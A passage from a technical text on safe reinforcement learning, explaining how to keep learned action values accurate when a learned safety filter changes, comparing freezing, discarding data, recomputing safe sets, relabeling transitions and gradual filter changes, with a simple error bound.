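The task values have no guarantee. The filter's safety also depends on the model's accuracy. In tests on the cart, every sampled action in the certain region had a one-step prediction error below 0.01, but small errors can add up over many steps.

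### Keeping the values up to date

Freezing the filter before task training has the strongest theoretical support. In tabular Q-learning, the standard convergence proof applies once the filter stops changing, because convergence doesn't depend on the initial values and the remaining step sizes still sum to infinity. If the software reuses stored transitions, the share collected under earlier versions of the filter must fall to zero. Freezing doesn't fix the filter's mistakes, so the learned values may be correct for a filter that is unsafe.

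Discarding old data removes outdated outcomes but can also remove valid experience. Dyna-SAuR tests freezing and discarding together, so its experiments don't isolate the effect of either. The derivation above implies that discarding removes the bias from outdated proposals, but these experiments don't measure this effect.

Recomputing the safe sets keeps more of the data. For each stored executed action, the software applies the current filter to the next state before taking the maximum. In the earlier example, this immediately gives left a target of 0.9 instead of 9. Recomputing is less effective when a new filter allows more actions, because the agent has no data on the newly allowed ones. If the agent has never tried fast and its entry still holds an initial value of 8, allowing fast raises the target for left to 7.2 until the agent tries it. This remedy follows from the contraction argument,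 but none of the three learned-filter experiments tests it. Recomputing requires extra calls to the filter, which can slow training.

Software that learns from proposed actions can also reuse old data if it stored the executed actions. A filter leaves allowed actions unchanged, so an old transition whose executed action is still allowed shows what happens when the agent proposes that action now. The software can relabel the transition with the executed action as the proposal and recalculate any penalty for corrections. This also follows from the derivations rather than from an experiment.

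The last option is to change the filter slowly. Suppose each change moves the correct values by at most $\Delta$, and the updates before the next change reduce the largest error to a fraction $\rho$ of its size. Ignoring sampling noise, the error $e$ just before each change eventually satisfies

$$e \le \rho(e + \Delta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e \le \frac{\rho\Delta}{1-\rho}$$

If the agent halves its error between changes, the remaining error is at most $\Delta$. But allowing or blocking a single action can make $\Delta$ large, as when the value of left changed by 8.1. The filter can change more gradually when actions are continuous. If Q-values change by at most 1 per unit of braking, moving the boundary of the safe set by 0.05 in every state changes the correct values by at most 0.9 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.45.

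This bound limits the error but doesn't guarantee that it goes to zero while the filter keeps changing. Goodall and Belardinelli's convergence proof covers a shield that is still being learned, but only in the tabular case with non-negative rewards.
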